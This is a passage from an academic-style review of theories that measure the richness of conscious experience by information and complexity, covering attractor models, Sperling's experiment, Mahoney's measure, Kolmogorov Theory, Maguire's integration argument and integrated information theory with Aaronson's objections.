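Ji and colleagues use attractors to explain the loss of detail. An attractor is a stable state, or set of states, that a system settles into from many starting points, as a marble released anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom. In a network of neurons, an attractor can be a pattern of activity that keeps itself going and so works as a short-term memory. Ji and colleagues describe an artificial network that Sussillo and Barak trained to record whether the last pulse on each of three channels was positive or negative. The network developed eight attractors, one for each possible combination of positive and negative pulses.

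Settling into an attractor discards information, because many paths lead to the same one. The path that a brain's activity takes determines where it ends up, so

H(path) = H(attractor) + H(path|attractor)

If different paths can end in the same attractor, the last term is greater than zero, so the attractor must contain less information than the path. Ji and colleagues connect this result with global workspace theory. According to this theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a limited workspace that broadcasts it to the rest of the brain. Only patterns that last about a tenth of a second or more get broadcast, and Ji and colleagues take these to be attractors. Speech and long-term memory would then receive the attractor but not the path that led to it.

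How much experience goes unreported as a result depends on which states are conscious. If the whole path is conscious, people experience a great deal that they can never describe. If only the attractor is conscious, no experience is lost at this step. Ji and colleagues assume only that the path fully determines the experience, from which it follows that

H(experience) ≤ H(path)

This is a precise version of the claim that complexity sets an upper bound on richness. But it follows from their assumption, so it is not independent evidence for the bound.

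The path may also contain a lot of noise that makes no difference to experience. Ji and colleagues mention recordings from the auditory cortex of mice, where small groups of neurons each had one to three distinct patterns of activity and switched abruptly between them. A simple classifier identified sounds with 86.2% accuracy when given only the pattern each group was in. Giving it the full activity raised accuracy only to 87.3%, so the patterns kept nearly all the information the classifier could use.

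Language loses far more. A message of n characters from an alphabet of 256 carries at most 8n bits, so "I saw a fat cat" carries at most 120. The sentence leaves out the cat's colour, pose and surroundings. Even if experience consists only of the attractor, many different attractors would lead a person to say the same sentence, and a listener couldn't tell which had occurred.

### Alice and Bob

How much of an experience a listener grasps depends partly on the listener's own mind. Ji and colleagues imagine that when Alice thinks about tennis, Bob almost always thinks about Beethoven. Anyone who knew this could infer Alice's thought from Bob's, so the conditional entropy is low. But the two experiences are very different, and a program would need a lot of extra information to turn a description of Bob's thought into a description of Alice's, so the conditional Kolmogorov complexity is high.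 Ji and colleagues prefer this second measure for comparisons between people because it reflects how much two experiences differ, not just whether one predicts the other.

They also derive a limit on how badly communication can go. Let s be Alice's experience and m her message, and let A and B be descriptions of how Alice's and Bob's brains work, in the form of the probabilities of their possible states. Then, on average,

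K(s|m, B) ≤ H(S|m) + K(A|B) + constant

The left side is the amount of information Bob lacks. H(S|m) is how much someone who knew exactly how Alice's brain works would still lack after receiving the message, and K(A|B) is the length of the shortest program that turns a description of Bob's brain into one of Alice's. If H(S|m) is 1,000 bits and K(A|B) is 10,000 bits, Bob lacks at most about 11,000 bits plus a constant. If his brain worked exactly like Alice's, the limit would be about 1,000 bits.

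Ji and colleagues conclude that people communicate their experiences better to those who resemble them. Their clearest case is a man blind from birth who hears someone describe the colour red. They say the same of Mary, the philosopher Frank Jackson's imaginary scientist who has never seen colour. The formula supports this conclusion only in part, because it sets only a maximum on how much of an experience is lost in communication. Two very different people might still communicate a particular experience well if their brains were alike in the respects that mattered for it. *Now is the time*, which applies the model to research on interpersonal experience, describes the model as tentative.

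### How much people see

None of these formulas gives the number of bits in a typical experience, and researchers disagree widely about it. Much of the dispute goes back to an experiment that the psychologist George Sperling published in 1960. He showed people grids of letters for a twentieth of a second. When a grid had three rows of four letters, they could usually name four or five of the twelve, though they often said they had seen more. In other trials, a high, medium or low tone indicated which row to report, and they could then name about three of its four letters. The tone sounded only after the letters had disappeared, so they couldn't have known in advance which row to study. They must therefore have had about three letters available from each row, or nine in all. This advantage disappeared if the tone came about a second after the letters had gone.

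The philosopher Ned Block thinks that Sperling's participants experienced all or nearly all of the letters in detail, although they could hold only about four in working memory. He distinguishes phenomenal consciousness (what an experience is like) from access consciousness (what a person can use for reasoning, speech and action), and thinks that experience "overflows" access. *From structure to experience* rejects Block's distinction because the distinction assumes that the quality of an experience can be separated from its availability for reasoning and report.

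In *What is the Bandwidth of Perceptual Experience?* (2016), Michael Cohen, Daniel Dennett and Nancy Kanwisher argue against overflow that people see a few objects in detail and only a summary of the rest, such as its average colour and texture. People therefore see more than a handful of objects, but much less than they think they do. On this account, Sperling's participants could have seen a grid full of letter-like shapes. Their brains briefly stored the identities of most of the letters, but they became conscious only of those in the row that the tone picked out.

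Block's supporters can point out that participants said they had seen more letters than they could name. Ji and colleagues explain that this testimony doesn't settle the matter, because the attractor could contain the letters in the chosen row, a summary of the whole grid, and an estimate of how much detail the summary left out. Participants would then report truthfully that there had been more to see, whether or not they had ever been conscious of the missing detail.

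*Are We Underestimating the Richness of Visual Experience?* (Andrew Haun and co-workers, 2017) argues that the usual experiments make experience look poorer than it is because they restrict people to a few answers. Someone who has to say whether two pictures are the same or different provides at most one bit of information, however much they saw. The paper calls for researchers to analyse much fuller reports. These would raise the estimate of what people can access, but they could not reveal experience that nobody can report.

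More recent work has focused on peripheral vision, where people seem to see far more detail than they can make out. *Deflating inflation* describes the view over San Francisco from Coit Tower, which seems full of detail everywhere, even though people can't identify a playing card in their peripheral vision. *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?* (Beatson, Metzger and Toscani, 2026) reports that the density of the eye's cone cells falls more than tenfold within the central few tens of degrees. People don't compensate by looking at everything in turn. When making a peanut butter sandwich, for example, they look almost only at the jar, the knife, the bread and their hands. They remember roughly three or four objects from one eye movement to the next, and they often miss large changes to a scene while their eyes are moving.

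One explanation of these findings is that people overestimate what they see. Dennett argued that we can get more detail whenever we move our eyes, so we wrongly assume the detail was in our experience all along. Vision scientists call this overestimation inflation. Beatson and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged the tilt of a striped patch in their peripheral vision, either alone or with a similar patch on each side. The neighbouring patches make the target harder to see, yet people who answered wrongly were more confident when the neighbours were there. Beatson and colleagues point out that the experiment didn't compare peripheral with central vision, so it can't show that people are especially overconfident about the periphery.

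They think overconfidence alone may not explain the impression of richness. They propose that the brain extends what it finds at the centre of gaze outwards and uses past experience to fill in what is missing, especially where a person directs attention. The periphery would then look detailed because the brain had added the detail. This would complicate measuring richness in bits, because an experience could seem full of detail and still contain few bits. If the brain fills in the edges of a brick wall by repeating the bricks at the centre, a short program can describe the whole wall, and the extra bricks add almost nothing to K(x).

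*An embarrassment of richnesses* argues that visual experience could be as rich as it seems even though people miss changes and are overconfident. Someone who doesn't notice that an object has disappeared may have experienced both scenes in detail but failed to compare them. This argument defends this view against an objection, but gives no positive evidence for it beyond people's impressions of their own experience.

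Estimates of information flow are compatible with experience being either rich or sparse. *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025) cites earlier figures of tens of megabits per second for the optic nerve and at most a few hundred bits per second for conscious report. These figures differ by a factor of tens of thousands or more. Neither measures experience, because the optic nerve carries signals that never become conscious, and people may experience more than they have time to report.

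### Reported, accessible and felt richness

The claim that richness tracks computational complexity makes different predictions depending on whether richness means the detail people report, the detail they could report if asked, or the detail their experience contains. In Sperling's experiment, people shown twelve letters reported four or five and had access to about nine. If Block is right, they may have experienced all twelve.

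Suppose researchers record brain activity while people look at grids of four letters and grids of twelve. People can name about four letters from either grid, so a complexity measure that tracks reported richness should hardly change. A measure that tracks accessible richness should roughly double. On Block's view, the detail people experience might triple, while on Cohen, Dennett and Kanwisher's view it should increase much less, because most of the twelve letters contribute only to a summary.

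If the measured complexity did triple, that would fit Block's version of the claim, but his opponents could reply that the extra complexity came from unconscious processing of the extra letters. They would measure only the activity that carries the few detailed items and the summary, while Block would also include earlier visual activity that never reaches working memory. Researchers can test the claim for reported or accessible richness without settling this dispute. To test it for felt richness, they first have to decide which brain activity belongs to the experience, and people's reports may not be enough to decide this.

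## Theories that measure experience by algorithmic complexity

To count the detail in an experience, one normally has to decide which brain activity belongs to it. Mahoney avoids this decision by comparing the mind before an event with the mind after it. If S1 is an agent's state before it observes the event and S2 is its state afterwards, he measures the agent's experience of the event as

K(S2|S1)

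An event's score is the length of the shortest program that gets from S1, the state before the event, to S2, the state after it. An event that changes nothing scores zero, and one that leaves a lot of new information in S2 scores highly.

### Mahoney's measure

Mahoney starts from the signs that a person has experienced something. They can recall it, they expect it more strongly in similar circumstances, and they seek it out if it helped them or avoid it if it hurt them. Each is a change in the person's mental state that would not have happened if they had been unconscious or somewhere else. Two events also leave more to remember than one, so a measure of this change should increase as a person experiences more.

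Mahoney then argues that experience belongs to computations. Like Chalmers, he thinks a person whose neurons were replaced with equivalent devices would presumably keep their experience. He infers that any computer that computed the same function as the brain would also have experience. This is a big step, because the replacement devices preserve the brain's whole pattern of interaction, while a computer could compute the same function by a completely different method. He offers K(S2|S1) only as one possible measure of whatever some computations have and rocks lack.

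A file-compression program such as zip shows all three of Mahoney's signs. It predicts the next symbol in a file so that it can give likely symbols short codes. After reading a symbol, it assigns that symbol a higher probability in the same context. Mahoney counts unpacking the file as recall, because it recovers the exact sequence the program read, and he treats short output as the goal the program learns to pursue. He concludes that if humans have experience, so do compression programs. He estimates a person's capacity for experience since birth as between 10^9 bits, an estimate of long-term memory, and 10^15 bits, the number of synapses in the brain. The lower figure is only 125 megabytes, so by this measure a program compressing a large enough file could have as much experience as a person has in a lifetime.

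Mahoney also works out what would follow if it were wrong to harm things that have experience, though he takes no position on whether it is. Torturing someone would be acceptable if their brain were then restored to its earlier state, because S2 would be the same as S1. Creating a person and later killing them would also be acceptable, whatever happened in between, because there is no mental state before or after. Killing animals to save humans would be acceptable because humans have bigger brains and so more capacity for experience. He notes that the same argument could be used to defend killing humans for the benefit of a superhuman intelligence. It wouldn't always favour humans over animals, because elephants have bigger brains than humans.

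### Erased torture, dreams and noise

The result about torture arises because the measure compares only the states at the start and end of a period. Suppose the torture lasts from noon until one o'clock, and a minute later the torturer restores the victim's brain to its noon state. Between noon and one o'clock the victim's state changes a great deal, so K(S2|S1) is large. Between noon and a minute past one, K(S2|S1) is zero, although that period includes all of the torture. The measure therefore counts the change that remains at the end of a period, not the experience during it. That change is usually a reasonable guide to what someone experienced, but it fails when they forget. Adding up the changes over many short steps would include the torture, but the total could then depend on how short the steps were.

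Dreams cause trouble even when people remember them. A sleeping brain receives little input, so one can treat it roughly as a closed system. If it also follows deterministic rules, and the description of S1 includes its wiring, then, as with any deterministic program, the later state adds little to the earlier one beyond the number of steps, t:

K(S2|S1) ≤ K(t) + constant

An hour-long dream takes 3.6 million steps of one millisecond each, and writing down that number takes about 22 bits. The constant is the same for every dream, so no hour-long dream could score much higher than another, however eventful it was. If some of the brain's activity is random, K(S2|S1) could be much larger, but the extra bits would describe the randomness, not the story of the dream.

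Noise, by contrast, gets a high score. If a powerful magnetic pulse set a billion bits of a woman's memory at random, K(S2|S1) would be about a billion bits, because random strings are almost never compressible. That is a lifetime of experience on Mahoney's lower estimate. A novel of half a million characters contains at most four million bits, so memorising one word for word would score at most 1/250 as much. Yet the pulse might feel like a brief flash, or like nothing at all. Mahoney could replace K with a measure that gives noise a low score, such as sophistication, but the dream would still score almost nothing.

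### Kolmogorov Theory

Giulio Ruffini, of the company Neuroelectrics, focuses on how well a mind compresses what it senses rather than how much it stores. He set out his Kolmogorov Theory in *An algorithmic information theory of consciousness* (2017), where he takes the existence of consciousness as an axiom and asks what gives experience its structure. In *The Algorithmic Agent Perspective and Computational Neuropsychiatry*, Ruffini, Castaldo and colleagues (2024) define "structured experience" as the spatial, temporal and conceptual organisation of our experience of the world and ourselves. For example, someone in a kitchen sees cups on a table and a kettle that has just boiled, rather than a jumble of coloured patches.

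The theory applies to what Ruffini calls algorithmic agents. An agent builds compressive models of the world, rates its situation with a single number called valence, and plans its actions to make that number as high as possible. Valence corresponds to how good or bad the agent feels. A primer on the Kolmogorov Theory website gives a thermostat as a simple example. The thermostat's model has two states, "cold" and "ok". It ranks ok above cold and turns the heating on when the room is cold. Animals and plants are agents too. *Pattern, Persist! Algorithmic Information Conservation and the Thermodynamics of Agency* (2026) argues that cells that follow chemical trails and language models that use tools are both called agents because they share this structure.

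Ruffini, Lopez-Sola and colleagues (2024), in *Kolmogorov Theory*, say that all agents have structured experience, with pleasure or pain. This would include the thermostat but probably not zip, which doesn't plan or act on the world, so Ruffini and Mahoney disagree about which simple machines have experience. Ruffini, Lopez-Sola and Sanchez-Todo (2022), in *Towards an algorithmic information theory of consciousness (KT)*, don't try to explain why agents have experience at all, but they say the theory fits most naturally with panpsychism, the view that mind is everywhere.

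The central hypothesis is that an agent has structured experience to the extent that it has access to "encompassing, accurate, and compressive models" for interacting with the world. On this view, the length and structure of the program the agent is running determine the structure of its experience, and the experience occurs when the model's output matches data from the world. Ruffini and colleagues treat valence separately, writing an emotional state as a pair, E = (Model, Valence), so two people with the same model could have equally structured experiences while one was content and the other miserable. They define depression as persistently low valence, which might come from an inaccurate model, a faulty way of rating situations, poor planning or a bad environment.

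### Short models of a varied world

In the 2022 version of the theory, "compressive" means that the model has a low K, and "encompassing" means that it shares a lot of information with the world. The measure of shared information is the mutual algorithmic information,

M(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y)

where K(x, y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs both x and y. If x and y have nothing in common, a program for both is about as long as the two separate programs together, and M is close to zero. *The Algorithmic Regulator* uses this quantity to define what it is to contain a model. A system R contains a model of a world W if M(W:R) is greater than zero, which means that knowing R makes W shorter to describe.

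Ruffini and colleagues use the example of a film of a moving hand. A function f generates each frame from a few numbers θ, which specify the position of the hand and the angle of view. Suppose the film has 1,000 frames, each with a million black or white pixels. Storing it pixel by pixel takes a billion bits. If specifying f takes 100,000 bits and specifying θ takes 200 bits per frame, an agent that has worked out how hands move needs only 300,000 bits. Both methods reproduce every frame, but Kolmogorov Theory associates more structured experience with the shorter one. The theory therefore contradicts the claim that longer programs bring richer experience.

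The shortest programs don't necessarily bring the richest experience, because an agent can't share more information with the world than the agent itself contains. Ignoring small terms, M(W:R) is at most K(R), so a model of 1,000 bits can't capture a million bits of structure. A world that contains faces, weather and music as well as hands needs a longer model, and an agent with such a model can have a more varied experience. On this theory, a longer model allows richer experience only when the extra length captures more of the world.

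The two formulas are not enough by themselves to deal with random data. An agent that memorised a million coin tosses would have what Ruffini defines as the optimal model, and would share a million bits with its world. The theory can exclude this case by requiring a model to be much shorter than the data it generates. The Kolmogorov Theory primer suggests this when it describes quoting data word for word as a failure to understand it.

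But a blank wall meets that requirement better than almost anything, and far better than a busy street. The primer names three dimensions of richness: how compressive the model is, how much of the agent's input and output it accounts for, and how well its predictions match the data. Someone looking at a blank wall could do extremely well on all three. Mutual information correctly ranks the street above the wall, because the wall has very little information to share, but it would rank the agent that memorised the coin tosses above both. Requiring both compression and high mutual information might work, since noise can't be compressed and the wall has little mutual information. The central hypothesis doesn't specify how to combine the two, so it doesn't yet give a single measure of richness for comparing experiences.

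Ruffini's more recent work describes the structure of a model in another way. Ruffini, Castaldo and Vohryzek (2025), in *Structured Dynamics in the Algorithmic Agent*, consider a program that generates pictures of cats. Each picture has a huge number of pixels, but a much smaller set of numbers specifies the cat's shape, pose and so on. Smoothly changing these numbers turns any picture of a cat into any other. For an agent to track such pictures, its activity has to satisfy two conditions:

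dx/dt = f(x; w, I_θ)

g(x) ≈ I_θ

Here x is the activity of the agent's network, w is the strength of its connections, I_θ is the picture with settings θ, and g(x) is the agent's prediction of the picture. The first equation describes how the activity changes, and the second requires the prediction to match the picture. Because the match must hold for every θ, the network must respond to changes in the cat in an orderly way, and Ruffini and colleagues argue that its activity will stay within a small region of its possible states. Recognising a cat limits the activity to one region, and recognising a white cat with blue eyes limits it to a smaller region inside the first.

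An account of richness could count how many independent features the model tracks. Such a count could distinguish a blank wall, which has few features that vary, from a street, which has many. But the equations describe only how a network follows its input. It remains a hypothesis that the structure of the network's activity is also the structure of its experience, and researchers would need people's reports to test it.

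### What the theory predicts for brain signals

Ruffini (2017) argues that brains running compressive models can produce signals that are "entropic but hierarchically organized", so a short model need not produce simple-looking signals. A standard compressor might miss most of this organisation, as it would with the digits of π. High Lempel-Ziv complexity is therefore compatible with a short model, but it would also be expected from a brain producing noise.

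This ambiguity matters in research on psychedelic drugs. In 2023, Ruffini's group compared brain scans of people on LSD and on a placebo. According to *Kolmogorov Theory References (with Abstract Summaries)*, the algorithmic complexity of brain activity was higher on LSD. *Restoring oscillatory dynamics in Alzheimer's disease* reports that a simulated psychedelic also raised the Lempel-Ziv complexity of simulated electrical signals in computer models of individual brains. That result can show that the models behave like real brains in this respect, but there are no reports of experience to compare with the simulated signals.

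The Kolmogorov Theory primer interprets the rise as a sign that the person's model has become "less compressive" and easier to revise. The primer also counts compressiveness as a dimension of richness, so psychedelics should reduce richness in that respect. Yet people often describe psychedelic experiences as unusually rich. Ruffini could reply that the experience contains more but is less organised. Mago and colleagues, who include two of Ruffini's regular co-authors, instead take experience to be richer when the model is more complex. The two views differ on whether a more elaborate but less efficient model makes an experience richer.

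The primer proposes settling such questions by measuring how compressive, broad and accurate a person's model is, and comparing the results with how rich the person says their experience was. This would be a much more direct test than compressing brain signals, but researchers would first have to identify the model in the brain. They couldn't work out the ideal model and assume that the brain uses it, because K is uncomputable and Ruffini and colleagues accept that agents use approximations. *Navigating Complexity* (2026) studies these approximations with a toy agent that has limited data and computing power and compresses pages from a large library. Researchers also have little earlier work to build on. Koculak and Wierzchoń (2022), in *How much consciousness is there in complexity?*, point out that researchers have mostly used complexity to tell states of consciousness apart and have done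 little to study the contents of consciousness.

Another objection is that Ruffini has the direction wrong. *Information generation as a functional basis of consciousness* argues that consciousness goes with decompression, in which the brain generates a detailed representation from a compact one. For example, the intention to reach for a cup is compact, and the brain expands it into predictions of what the hand will see and feel. *The science of consciousness does not need another theory* raises the worry that the expanded version is only more redundant, with no more information than the compact one. It answers that the brain also uses its knowledge of the context, so the predictions can contain information that the intention lacked.

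The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because Ruffini defines a model as a program that generates data, and running that program is a form of decompression. But the disagreement matters for measuring richness. Counting the elements in the expanded representation will reveal much more detail than measuring its K, since a short program can generate a large, repetitive picture.

### The space of possible trajectories

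Tomer Fekete and Shimon Edelman's *Towards a Computational Theory of Experience* (2011) also concerns the shape of brain activity. Fekete and Edelman think that an experience is a trajectory, the path that a brain's activity takes through the space of its possible states, and not a single state. If it were a single state, they argue, inactive neurons would help determine what the experience was like. They measure the richness of experience by the representational capacity of the space of trajectories in which it unfolds.

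The structure of this space matters as well as its size. Random activity can follow an enormous number of trajectories, but they don't fall into meaningful groups. In a waking brain, the trajectories for seeing different faces might lie close together and far from those for hearing different tunes. Fekete and Edelman can therefore give noise a low score without finding the shortest program that would produce it. A short program can also have a highly structured set of possible trajectories, so in their theory richness need not increase with program length.

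Their measure is poorly suited to tracking changes in experience from one moment to the next. When a woman turns from a blank wall to a busy street, her brain follows a different trajectory, but the set of trajectories it could follow may stay the same, and the measure would then give both experiences equal richness. The theory works better for comparing conditions that change what the brain can do, such as wakefulness and anaesthesia. A defender could try to measure the structure of the single trajectory as well, but would then need a way to separate meaningful detail from noise.

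### Whether a computation can integrate experience

The theories so far assume that a computation can have experience, or at least that one can describe an experience by the computation behind it. Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2014), in *Is Consciousness Computable?*, use Kolmogorov complexity to argue that no computation could produce a completely integrated experience. Their first premise, taken from integrated information theory, is that conscious experience is integrated. They imagine a device in a candle factory that can identify a million smells, far more than the roughly 10,000 they attribute to humans. The device looks up each smell separately, so its response to chocolate would stay the same if someone deleted the other 999,999 entries. When a person smells chocolate, by contrast, the effects spread through her memories, so a neurosurgeon would find it very hard to remove that one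 experience without disturbing anything else.

They also assume that integration loses no information. They argue that memories would gradually decay if each new experience destroyed part of what the brain had already stored. The function that encodes experiences must therefore be one-to-one, so that different inputs always lead to different brain states.

Their third premise is a definition. Let z be the information to be encoded, and let m(z) be the brain state that encodes it. The function m is integrating if, for any other input z′,

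K(m(z′)|m(z)) ≥ K(m(z′)) − K(z′|z)

They use a slightly different version of K, but the argument is the same. If z′ differs from z in one small detail, K(z′|z) is tiny, and the right-hand side is almost the full complexity of m(z′). Someone who wanted to change one detail of Amy's memory would then get almost no help from knowing the current state of her brain.

No computable function can do this. To see why, suppose m is computable. Let z be a random string of n bits, and let z′ be the same string with the first bit flipped. Given m(z), a program can try every string until it finds the one that m maps to m(z), then flip the first bit and compute m(z′). The length of this program doesn't depend on n, so K(m(z′)|m(z)) is at most a constant. But if m were integrating, K(m(z′)|m(z)) would have to be about n bits, which is a contradiction for large n.

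Maguire, Moser and Maguire (2016), in *Understanding Consciousness as Data Compression*, extend the result to partial integration. They define the edit difficulty of a function f at z as the smallest value of

K(f(z)|f(z′)) / K(f(z))

for any z′ that differs slightly from z. The value lies between 0, when knowing the edited state makes the original trivial to produce, and 1, when it doesn't help at all. They prove that no computable function keeps this value above a fixed positive number for every input. In their view, one must give up either the idea that people have integrated consciousness or the idea that our language is strong enough to describe consciousness objectively.

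The main objection is that Amy's brain is a physical system, so if it obeys physical laws and loses no information, its changes should be reversible in principle. Maguire and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and reply that integration may be relative to an observer. On this view, people who call a system conscious are acknowledging that they can't break it down into independent parts. The reply requires no new physics, but it weakens the conclusion, because an ordinary computer program can also be too complicated for people to break down, and so could be integrated in the same sense.

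The proof also depends on K putting no limit on running time. If z has 1,000 bits, the program may have to try about 10^301 strings, which no physical computer could do. Modern encryption is computable, yet someone without the key can't change one chosen word of an encrypted message in any reasonable time. A computable process could likewise make a memory impossible to edit in practice. The example of Amy and the neurosurgeon supports only this practical kind of integration, which the theorem doesn't rule out.

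The first two premises are also open to doubt. People forget a great deal, and may lose information for good. Maguire and colleagues reply that deciding what is safe to forget requires lossless compression, but this doesn't show that the brain keeps the rest intact. They also mention experiments in which researchers gave mice a false memory of fear or weakened an old one. They ask whether such editing could become precise enough to make you believe that your toothbrush was green instead of blue without affecting anything else you know. If so, they say, the human mind would be no different from the smell detector.

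Even if all the premises were true, edit difficulty would not measure richness. Because it is a ratio, it indicates how thoroughly the brain has bound information together, not how much information there is. Seeing a blank wall and seeing a busy street could both have an edit difficulty of 1.

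## Integrated information and the role of causal structure

Maguire and colleagues took from integrated information theory (IIT) the premise that experience is integrated. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed IIT in 2004. It identifies each experience with a mathematical structure made up of causes and effects among the parts of a physical system, and it measures the amount of experience with a single number, Φ (phi), calculated from that structure. Tononi and his co-workers deny that the structure is an algorithm, so they link experience to a kind of complexity while rejecting computational functionalism.

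*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) sets out the current version of the theory. It defines Φ differently from earlier versions, so a value calculated under an old definition may not hold under the new one.

### The photodiode and the camera

Tononi introduces the theory by comparing a person with a photodiode, a simple light sensor. Both face a screen that is either lit or dark, and each responds to light differently than to dark. When the screen is dark, the photodiode rules out only one alternative, that the screen is lit. The person rules out an enormous number, including every frame of every film the screen could have shown. This suggests that the amount of experience depends on how many alternatives a system can distinguish.

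A digital camera shows that having many possible states isn't enough for experience. A sensor with a million on-off photodiodes has 2^1,000,000 possible states and can record a million bits, yet few people think a camera sees anything. Tononi's explanation is that the million bits belong to a million separate devices. If someone cut the sensor into a million pieces, each photodiode would respond to light exactly as before. In *A "Complex" Theory of Consciousness* (Scientific American, 2009), the neuroscientist Christof Koch makes the same point about the family photographs on his laptop. The hard disk holds 60 gigabytes, but nothing in it links one picture of his daughter to the next, whereas his memories of her are heavily linked.

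### Cause-effect structure and Φ

Calculating Φ starts with a set of units, such as neurons or logic gates, and a table of how likely the system is to move from each state to each of the others. Filling in the table means putting the system into every possible state, including states it would never reach by itself.

The next step is to measure how strongly the current state s determines a possible next state s′. The formula is

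ii(s, s′) = p(s′|s) log₂ [p(s′|s) / p(s′)]

where p(s′) is the average probability of s′ over all the states the system might have been in. Suppose six units form a ring, and each one copies the on-or-off state of the unit before it without error. The current state makes one next state certain, while the average probability of that state is 1/64, so the value is log₂ 64 = 6. Albantakis and colleagues call the unit of this measure an ibit, for "intrinsic bit".

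A system is irreducible if dividing it into parts would change what it does to itself. To measure this, one cuts some of the connections, replaces the signals they carried with random noise, and calculates

φ = p(s′|s) log₂ [p(s′|s) / p_cut(s′|s)]

where p_cut is the probability after the cut. Cutting the ring into two halves breaks two connections. The two units that relied on them now end up in the right state only half the time, so the probability of the correct next state falls from 1 to 1/4, and φ is log₂ 4 = 2 ibits. One does a similar calculation for the system's previous state and keeps the smaller result.

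A system's φ is the value for its weakest cut, the one that does the least damage relative to the number of connections it could sever. The ring's weakest cut divides it into equal halves. The camera sensor's φ is zero because its photodiodes don't affect each other.

Many overlapping sets of units can have a φ above zero. According to IIT, only the set with the highest φ has an experience, and Albantakis and colleagues call this set a complex. In one of their six-unit networks, a group of four units has a slightly higher φ than the whole network, so the other two units play no part in that group's experience.

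The last step is to examine every subset of the complex. A subset contributes a "distinction" if it has an irreducible cause and an irreducible effect within the complex. Distinctions are joined by "relations" when their causes or effects overlap. Together, the distinctions and relations make up the cause-effect structure. Each has its own φ, and Φ is the total:

Φ = sum of φ over all distinctions and relations

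Albantakis and colleagues identify the structure with the quality of the experience and Φ with its quantity. Two experiences could therefore have the same Φ and still feel quite different.

Φ depends heavily on how the units are connected. Albantakis and colleagues compare two networks of six units. The first is a ring with occasional copying errors, in which only single units contribute distinctions, and its Φ is 7.65. The second, a "specialized lattice", has many more connections. It has 24 distinctions and over 600,000 relations, and its Φ is 6,747, nearly 900 times as high. Both networks have 64 possible states, so counting states would not distinguish them.

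Φ also depends on what inactive units could have done. In a five-unit network with a Φ of 10.79, switching one active unit off raised Φ, because the number of relations increased. When Albantakis and colleagues instead fixed the unit off, so that it could no longer switch on, Φ fell to 3.31. Fekete and Edelman considered it a fault in a theory if inactive neurons helped to determine an experience, but proponents of IIT accept this consequence. The definition also implies that a more active brain need not have a higher Φ, so a woman's Φ need not rise when she turns from a blank wall to a busy street.

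Nobody can check this, because nobody has calculated Φ for a real physical system. Even a network of six units could have up to 2^63 − 1 relations (about nine quintillion) to calculate. *Integrated information theory*, by Adam Barrett and his co-workers, describes a deeper problem. Φ is defined only for systems whose next state depends on their present state alone. In the usual models of the brain, the next state also depends on earlier states, so Φ is undefined for them. The measures that researchers apply to brain recordings, including the perturbational complexity index, are therefore stand-ins for Φ, not approximations to it.

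### Aaronson and the conscious grid

In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* (2014), Aaronson argues that if Φ measures the amount of experience, some very simple systems are far more conscious than people, because their Φ is enormous. His main example is a system that treats n numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and calculates the polynomial's value at n points. Given 2, 5 and 1, for instance, it calculates 2 + 5x + x² at x = 1, 2 and 3 and returns 8, 16 and 26. Changing any one input changes every output. DVD players use similar calculations to correct errors.

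Aaronson used an earlier definition of Φ. For any division of a system into parts A and B, he measured how much the outputs of B vary when the inputs to A are random, did the same in the other direction, and added the results. Φ is this sum for the weakest division, after an adjustment for the sizes of the parts. In the polynomial example all divisions tie for weakest, which leaves Φ undefined. Aaronson therefore changed the system so that it calculates only half of the values and outputs each one twice. If the inputs are whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is a large prime, and the arithmetic wraps round at p, then

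Φ = (n/2) log₂ p

This value of Φ is half the information the system can hold, and it grows without limit as n increases. Aaronson thinks with n around 10^14, which he considers feasible on existing computers, Φ would exceed any plausible estimate for a human brain. He was also troubled that he had obtained this large value by making the system less integrated.

Aaronson was confident that someone could design a circuit with a very high Φ even if each logic gate connected to only a few others, as in real circuits. He pointed out that engineers already use sparse error-checking circuits in which every large group of outputs depends on every large group of inputs. Three wires per gate can be enough for this. He did not calculate Φ for such a circuit.

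Tononi accepted the conclusion and went further. According to Aaronson's *Giulio Tononi and Me*, he replied that even a flat square grid of XOR gates would be conscious. (An XOR gate outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1.) He asked readers to consider the experience of looking at a blank screen. Even this seemingly empty experience includes many places, each of which is left or right of others, above or below them, and near or far. Tononi thinks that some physical mechanism must account for these relations, and that a grid has the right causal structure to do so, whether its gates are on or off.

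Barrett and his colleagues later made this proposal more precise by describing how each connected patch of a grid corresponds to a region of visual space. The patches overlap in the same pattern as the regions a person can pick out on a blank screen. This match gives some reason to think that grid-like areas of the brain are involved in the experience of space. It doesn't show that a grid outside a brain has any experience, since a map can match a city's layout without sharing the city's other properties.

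Aaronson similarly objects that seeing a wall feels like something, but being a wall may not. He estimates that Φ grows roughly as √n for a square grid of n gates but stays small for a line of any length. He asks why a line of gates shouldn't be conscious, given that a person looking at a rope sees a rich order of points from left to right. This objection is somewhat weaker now that theorists associate a one-way chain of units with the feeling that time flows.

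His objection about the cerebellum is harder to answer. The cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons, compared with 16 billion in the cerebral cortex, and Tononi and Koch (2015) say in *Consciousness* that it appears just as complicated. Yet removing it hardly affects a person's consciousness. Tononi counts this in favour of IIT, because the cerebellum's modules have few connections between them, so it should have a low Φ. Aaronson replies that the cerebellum might have a separate experience of its own, which the person would know nothing about. He thinks that if Tononi can dismiss that possibility as implausible, critics can dismiss the conscious grid on the same grounds. The cases differ because people who lose their cerebellum can report that little has changed, while a grid can't report anything. But such reports show only that the cerebellum adds little to the person's own experience.

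Neither side disputes that a system with a simple rule can have a very high Φ. A description of the grid needs only the rule for a gate, how neighbouring gates connect, and the number of gates. If all the gates are off, the Kolmogorov complexity of a grid of n gates is at most about log₂ n bits plus a constant, while Φ grows much faster. If Φ measures richness, richness does not track Kolmogorov complexity.

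But Φ probably does not measure richness. The experience of an empty expanse contains a vast number of spatial relations, so it would score highly on a count of relations. It would not score highly on Kolmogorov complexity, the measure Ji and colleagues use, because a short program can generate all of those relations. Pautz (2015) points out in *What is Integrated Information Theory a Theory Of?* that if Φ is the amount of consciousness, a simple grid with ten times the Φ of your brain would have ten times as much consciousness as you.

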